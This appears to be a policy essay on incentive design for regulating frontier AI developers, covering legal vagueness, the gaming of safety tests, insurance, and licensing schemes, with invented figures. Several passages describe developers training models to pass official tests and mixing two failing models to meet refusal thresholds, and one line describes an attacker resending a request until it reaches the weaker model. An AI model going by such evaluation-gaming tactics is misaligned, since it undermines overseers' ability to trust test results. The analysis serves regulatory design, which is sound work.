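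Evaluators of frontier models get less practice than pollution inspectors, who can take a reading and soon learn whether a hunch was right. There are only a few dozen frontier releases a year, and an evaluator who clears a model may never learn whether it could have helped with a biological attack, because nobody tried to use it for one. Flaws that others find after release give some feedback. Evaluators could learn more from this feedback by recording before each release how likely they think a serious jailbreak is in the first three months, and later checking how accurate their estimates were.

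The EU's AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn, while Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but can't block them. In the US, CAISI's evaluators depend on developers' cooperation, and other Commerce Department officials imposed the June export controls. An evaluator who finds a danger may therefore have to persuade someone else to act while the developer is earning billions from its models.

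A deadline could make it harder to leave a warning unanswered. For example, a developer might have 30 days to fix a serious flaw that evaluators had found. After that, a restriction would apply automatically unless a named senior official gave written reasons for waiting. The evaluators would still judge what was dangerous, but no one could leave 31 warnings unanswered without explaining why. Evaluators might hesitate to call a flaw serious if they knew it would cause a dispute, so someone outside the office would need to check their grading.

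When a bank's collapse causes a large loss to the insurance fund, the 1991 banking law also requires an inspector general to review how the bank's supervisors behaved. Outsiders know what supervisors saw, and when, largely because of these reviews. The US government has published no comparable account of its decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Legislators could require an independent review whenever a model that officials had cleared contributes to serious harm, and give the reviewers every dated warning the evaluators wrote.

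## Which design rewards real spending on safety?

Developers have to pay for the safeguards that fix the flaws evaluators find, and they usually commit the money long before any official looks at the model. How much they spend, and on what, depends partly on how they expect officials to respond. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with polluters, careless drivers and telephone companies in mind.

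### How much a company spends when the law is vague

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied companies that have to choose their precautions before they know how much the law requires. In a simple version, the company pays a fixed penalty if it turns out to have spent too little. It chooses the spending *x* that minimises:

*x* + penalty × the chance that the law requires more than *x*

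Suppose the penalty is $200 million and the law will require $100 million in safety spending on average (all figures are invented). If the company knows the requirement exactly, it spends $100 million, because spending less brings the penalty and spending more is a waste. Now suppose the company doesn't know the requirement, and the possible requirements follow a normal, bell-shaped curve around $100 million. The standard deviation measures how vague the law is, and about two-thirds of the possible requirements lie within one standard deviation of the average.

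| Standard deviation ($m) | Best positive spending ($m) | Its total expected cost ($m) | Expected cost of spending nothing ($m) | What the company spends ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 125 | 200 | 120 |
| 50 | 148 | 182 | 195 | 148 |
| 60 | 145 | 190 | 190 | 145 or nothing |
| 80 | None worthwhile | – | 179 | Nothing |

A little vagueness makes the company over-comply. It keeps spending more until another dollar lowers the expected penalty by only a dollar. With a standard deviation of 10, it stops at about $120 million.

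Spending drops suddenly to nothing because spending a partial amount is the worst choice. With a standard deviation of 50, a company that spends $50 million still has an 84% chance of paying the penalty, so its expected cost is $218 million. It would do better to spend either $148 million or nothing. As the law gets vaguer, a safe margin costs more and protects the company less. Spending nothing also gets cheaper, because the law is more likely to turn out to require nothing (a 5% chance at a standard deviation of 60 and 11% at 80). Just above 60, spending nothing becomes the cheaper choice. At 80, even the most effective dollar of safety spending lowers the expected penalty by slightly less than a dollar.

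Changing the size of a fixed penalty is a clumsy way to adjust safety spending. With a standard deviation of 80, doubling the penalty to $400 million raises the company's spending from nothing to about $194 million, almost twice the average requirement. With a standard deviation of 10, officials who think $120 million is too much can't bring spending down to $100 million by reducing the penalty. Spending falls only to about $118 million, and once the penalty drops below roughly $122 million, the company spends nothing.

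Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, had already shown that a company's response to a vague standard depends on how heavily the law punishes a very small breach. If the penalty starts at zero and grows with the shortfall, a company has no reason to over-comply, and officials can prevent under-compliance by multiplying the penalty by the right amount. In the example, a penalty of $2 for each dollar of shortfall would make the company spend $100 million at every level of vagueness in the table. But a court would have to measure the shortfall, and if officials caught only half of all breaches, they would have to know this and charge $4 instead.

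*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people behaved roughly as the fixed-penalty model predicts. They over-complied when the required level varied a little and under-complied when it varied a lot. Even slight vagueness also made individuals' choices erratic, which may matter less for a developer with a legal department. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which models legal advice differently, concludes that less uncertainty tends to make companies more compliant, so theorists don't agree that a moderately vague law increases compliance.

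Vagueness may still be useful when companies differ. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that a precise requirement leads companies with very different costs to take exactly the required precautions, whereas under a vague one those with cheaper precautions take more of them. With a standard deviation of 50, a company that could buy protection at half the price would buy about 19% more of it than one paying full price. Companies may also judge what is reasonable by their own costs, so one with cheap safeguards will expect officials to be stricter.

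### Spending on what officials can see

In these models every dollar of precaution is real. A developer can also spend money on work that officials notice but that protects nobody.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test results may neglect curiosity and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward others that compete for the same time. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer can measure part of the work well.

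If a developer must reach a pass mark to release a model worth $500 million, it has a very strong incentive to work on what the test measures. If its best engineers can either raise the official score or look for attacks that no test covers, managers will want them to raise the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the jobs, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A regulator could similarly require a separate team to search for unknown flaws, and could judge that team without using test scores, though managers would still decide how many good engineers to put on it.

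Schuett and colleagues warn that precise rules can encourage box-ticking, but supervisors also see a great deal of paperwork. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, examined the EU AI Act and rules on online platforms, personal data and British finance. All of them rely mainly on companies' own systems for identifying risks, adding safeguards and monitoring failures. An official who checks that such a system exists may learn little about whether it works.

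Precise instructions help people who don't know what good work looks like. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018), participants did better on an editing task with specific instructions than with a vague standard. A new developer might also benefit from a detailed list of security measures, while an experienced one would learn little from it.

### Will officials keep their side of the bargain?

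A telephone company that spends $1 billion laying cables can't dig them up and sell them. A government might promise prices high enough to repay the investment, then cut them once the cables are in the ground. As long as the new prices cover its running costs, the company will keep operating, even though it won't recover its original investment. A company that expects this won't lay the cables.

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecom regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that many kinds of regulation could work, provided something restrained arbitrary decisions by officials. Without that restraint, companies would not invest for the long term. Some countries could credibly commit to it only through inflexible rules. Jamaica, for example, wrote the telephone company's permitted return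 into its licence.

Britain could allow more flexibility. In *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) attributed Britain's credibility to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts. They also noted that investment jumped as the country privatised British Telecom and introduced a new regulator, although growing competition could explain part of the jump. Case studies of five countries can't establish how much of the difference came from commitment, but they suggest that discretion is safer for investors where courts can hold officials to their promises.

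Safety spending is hard to recover too. A developer can't resell months of work on a classifier for its own model. Officials who promise quick approval to developers with strong safeguards can later demand more or approve a careless rival just as quickly. The government restricted Fable 5, for example, despite long testing of its safeguards. Unlike telephone companies, developers benefit from some of this spending whatever officials do, because good safeguards also protect their own secrets and customers.

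Under traditional rate-of-return regulation, American states let a telephone company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted profit. If the company cut its costs, it soon had to cut its prices as well. Under a price cap, the state instead limited prices for several years and promised that the company could keep what it saved. Greenstein, McMaster and Spiller (1995), in *The Effect of Incentive Regulation on Infrastructure Modernization*, studied how these schemes affected investment in fibre-optic cable and related equipment by all the large local telephone companies. According to Grantome's summary of Spiller's next research project, earlier work had found that price regulation led to more digital equipment than rate-of-return regulation, and that it worked better than schemes that made companies share high earnings with their customers.

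States chose their own schemes for regulating telephone companies, perhaps with investment already in mind. *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation* (Abel, 2000) warns of pitfalls in this kind of research, including the timing of measurements and how researchers classify the schemes. Digital equipment also made a telephone network cheaper to run, whereas many AI safeguards save the developer nothing, so a stable rule might instead encourage the developer to find the cheapest way to pass.

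### The net neutrality conduct test

In 2015 the FCC combined three bright-line rules with a vague standard. The rules banned internet providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down, or taking payment to favour it. The standard, known as the "general conduct" rule, forbade them to interfere unreasonably with how people used the internet, and the commission would decide case by case what was unreasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the three bans, objected that the conduct rule was too vague.

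The conduct rule soon caused uncertainty for AT&T and Verizon, which let mobile customers watch some of the companies' own video without it counting against their data allowance. In January 2017 the commission's staff warned that this practice could harm competition. About three weeks later, under a new chairman, the commission closed the inquiry.

Economists and campaigners disagree about whether the 2015 order reduced investment. Hal Singer, an economist who criticised the order, calculated that capital spending by 12 large providers was 5.6% lower in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press, which had campaigned for it, found that listed providers invested 5% more in the two years after the vote than in the two years before. They compared different periods, and Singer left out some spending that had little to do with American broadband, such as AT&T's investment in Mexico.

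Neither figure isolates the effect of the conduct rule. The order also put broadband into a legal category that could have allowed the commission to regulate prices, which investors may have feared much more. Mobile companies also spend less once they finish building a new generation of network. The dispute therefore gives little reason to think that the vague standard did more or less harm to investment than the three precise bans beside it.

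### Two developers under three designs

Take two invented developers with equally capable models. Alder spends $80 million a year on protections that work, such as monitoring for attackers and guarding its model weights. Birch spends $20 million, mostly on documents, lawyers and training its model for the official tests. Leaving aside conscience and customers, the law makes Alder's extra $60 million worthwhile if:

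(Birch's chance of a sanction − Alder's chance) × the cost of the sanction > $60 million

| Sanction | Cost | Difference in chances needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1m | Impossible |
| Ten-day delay, at $20m a day | $200m | 30 percentage points |
| EU maximum fine on a turnover of $10bn | $300m | 20 points |
| Blocked release | $500m | 12 points |

Under a bright-line rule with a published test, both models might pass. Alder and Birch would then be equally likely to be penalized, so no penalty of any size would reward Alder. Alder could even do worse than Birch if it hasn't trained its model for the test. A rule distinguishes between the two developers when it requires a result that is hard to fake. For example, it might require that an outside team be given two weeks and a fixed budget to try to steal a dummy file from the system where the developer keeps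 its model weights. The developer would pass only if the team failed, and Birch's documents would not stop the team.

A broad standard lets supervisors give Alder credit for protections that no test covers. But if they judge mainly by documents, they may prefer Birch, which has paid for better ones. German supervisors approved bank models that later underestimated defaults, so official approval doesn't prove that a system works. Supervisors would learn more by asking to see the alerts each developer's monitoring raised last month and what staff did about them, or by running a disguised attack to see whether anyone noticed. If those checks give Alder a 10% chance of a sanction and Birch a 40% chance, even the ten-day delay is enough to repay the extra spending.

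An official with case-by-case discretion can reward Alder most directly. If each day of head start is worth $20 million, clearing Alder's model three days before Birch's repays the $60 million Alder spends on safety. But Alder has to set its budget before it knows whether officials will favour good safeguards. If it sees only a 50% chance that they will, the head start they would give it has to be six days for Alder to expect to break even. Birch could also use part of the money it saves on safety to lobby the official.

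Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found that companies can benefit from vague law if they need approval from a cautious official who accepts only proposals that easily meet the standard. A company gains if the official decides that the law requires very little, and if the official decides that it requires a great deal, the company is no worse off than if it had narrowly missed approval. Birch might therefore welcome vague criteria for releases, while Alder would want officials to announce in advance what they'll count.

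Outside such approval schemes, Baker and Raskolnikov found that vagueness hurts companies when officials focus on the worst breaches or punish the worst ones more heavily. This may explain why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept stricter rules if those rules are clear.

### How detection, delay and rivals change the sum

Officials won't examine everything, so the sanction has to be larger. Suppose a thorough examination would be 40 percentage points more likely to lead to a sanction for Birch than for Alder. If officials examine every model, a sanction of $150 million is enough. If they examine one in four, the difference shrinks to 10 points and the sanction has to be $600 million. In the spending model, with a standard deviation of 10, the company spends nothing once officials detect fewer than about 61% of breaches.

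Alder's monitoring will detect attacks that Birch never notices, so Alder will report more incidents even though its model is safer. An official who counts reports will wrongly conclude that Birch's model is safer, and a developer that foresees this has a reason not to look for incidents. Regulators should therefore punish late or missing reports, and use outside testing to estimate how many incidents each developer missed.

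A penalty also deters less if it comes years later. For a company that discounts the future by 20% a year, a $150 million fine in five years is equivalent to paying about $60 million today. The fine would offset Alder's extra spending only if Birch were certain to pay it and Alder were certain not to. A delayed release costs money immediately, which is one reason it can influence a developer that would ignore a lawsuit.

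Competition can raise the cost of safety work well above what a developer spends on it. If Alder's extra work delays its model by two weeks and it loses $5 million a day in sales to Birch, the total cost rises from $60 million to $130 million. Avoiding the EU maximum fine would then repay Alder only if the work cut its chance of being fined by more than 43 percentage points, up from 20. A law that made both developers wait for the same checks would remove most of this disadvantage at home.

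*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes other ways competition weakens the motive to invest. Competitors can copy safety research that one company paid for, and a serious accident at Birch would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including Alder. A company may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe. If it has $10 billion and causes $100 billion of damage, other people bear most of the loss, so even a perfectly reliable court couldn't make the company take the full loss into account.

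### Ways to reward protection that works

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it takes certain listed precautions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. In the spending example, suppose the law guaranteed that $100 million was enough. With a standard deviation of 80, the company would raise its spending from nothing to $100 million. With a standard deviation of 50, it would cut its spending from $148 million to $100 million. A safe harbour is therefore most useful where the law is so vague that companies have given up trying to comply. Its main weakness is that companies have no legal reason to do more than the listed precautions, even if those stop working.

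A government could also offer faster review to developers whose safeguards have proved effective. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA tested a similar idea for medical software with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit. Companies with a good record would get a lighter review of each new product. The agency concluded that it would need new legislation to make the idea work. For AI developers the reward could be large, since saving five days is worth $100 million at the invented rate. The main difficulty is that a safeguard that worked on the last model may fail on the next, so officials would have to retest it, which would reduce the time saved.

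Outside auditors who don't depend on the developer's goodwill can check whether protections work. Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of independence in a separate experiment from the one on factory inspections in Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly and the plants polluted less. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit and few people qualified to do it. An audit firm that hopes to advise the same developers next year may still hesitate to criticise them, no matter who pays for the audit.

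Insurance could reward safer companies with lower premiums. Suppose Alder has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $2 billion and Birch has a 2% chance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, fair premiums would be $10 million for Alder and $40 million for Birch, and the $30 million difference would repay half of Alder's extra spending. If the insurer couldn't tell which company was safer, it would charge both $25 million, and Alder would get no discount for its extra spending.

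Insurance can also make companies more careless because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurers can more than offset this by inspecting companies, refusing to cover bad practice and paying for safety research, particularly when the risk is a catastrophe. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from a specialised insurer or one that the developers own jointly. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, though it did not fund the research. The main weakness is that insurers lack past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In other industries, insurers have sometimes attracted customers by charging too little, or settled for superficial checks.

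Researchers have recently used formal models to try to design tests that developers can't profitably game. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) showed that an employer can stop a worker from concentrating on the easier of two tasks by hiding which one will pay more. A regulator could likewise name four dangers and pick two at random for thorough testing before each release. The main drawback is that a cautious developer would face more risk, because it could do well on three of the dangers and still have a bad result if officials draw the fourth.

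In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) go further and ask whether a regulator can get unsafe developers to choose to stay out of the market. A developer pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. In an invented example, the fee is $10 million and officials try one randomly chosen attack on the model. The developer gets back $11 million if the attack fails and $1 million if it succeeds. If 10% of attacks succeed, the developer breaks even on average. At 5% it expects to gain $500,000, and at 20% it expects to lose $1 million. In practice, officials would use many attacks to reduce the effect of luck.

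Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme like this can separate good and bad developers perfectly only if no mixture of failing models can pass. Many rules don't meet that condition. For example, a law might require a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about hacking and 80% of those about biology. One model refuses 100% and 70%, and another refuses 70% and 100%, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 85% of both kinds and passes, although it improved neither model. An attacker could repeat a request until it reached the model that is weaker on that topic.

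A checklist of several requirements usually lets a developer pass by mixing two models that would each fail. A minimum average refusal rate prevents this, because a mixture of two models below the minimum is also below it. However, a model could then make up for weak protection against biological weapons by refusing more hacking requests. A regulator could instead ban every mixture of failing models, but this would exclude some developers that meet the law's requirements.

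The main practical weakness is that the expected loss may be too small to deter a developer. One that expects to earn $500 million from a release won't stay out to avoid an average loss of $1 million. In the model, the licence limits the developer's prices, and rivals don't affect its earnings. A regulator without that control over prices could base the length of the wait before release on the test results, since ten days are worth $200 million to the developer in the example.
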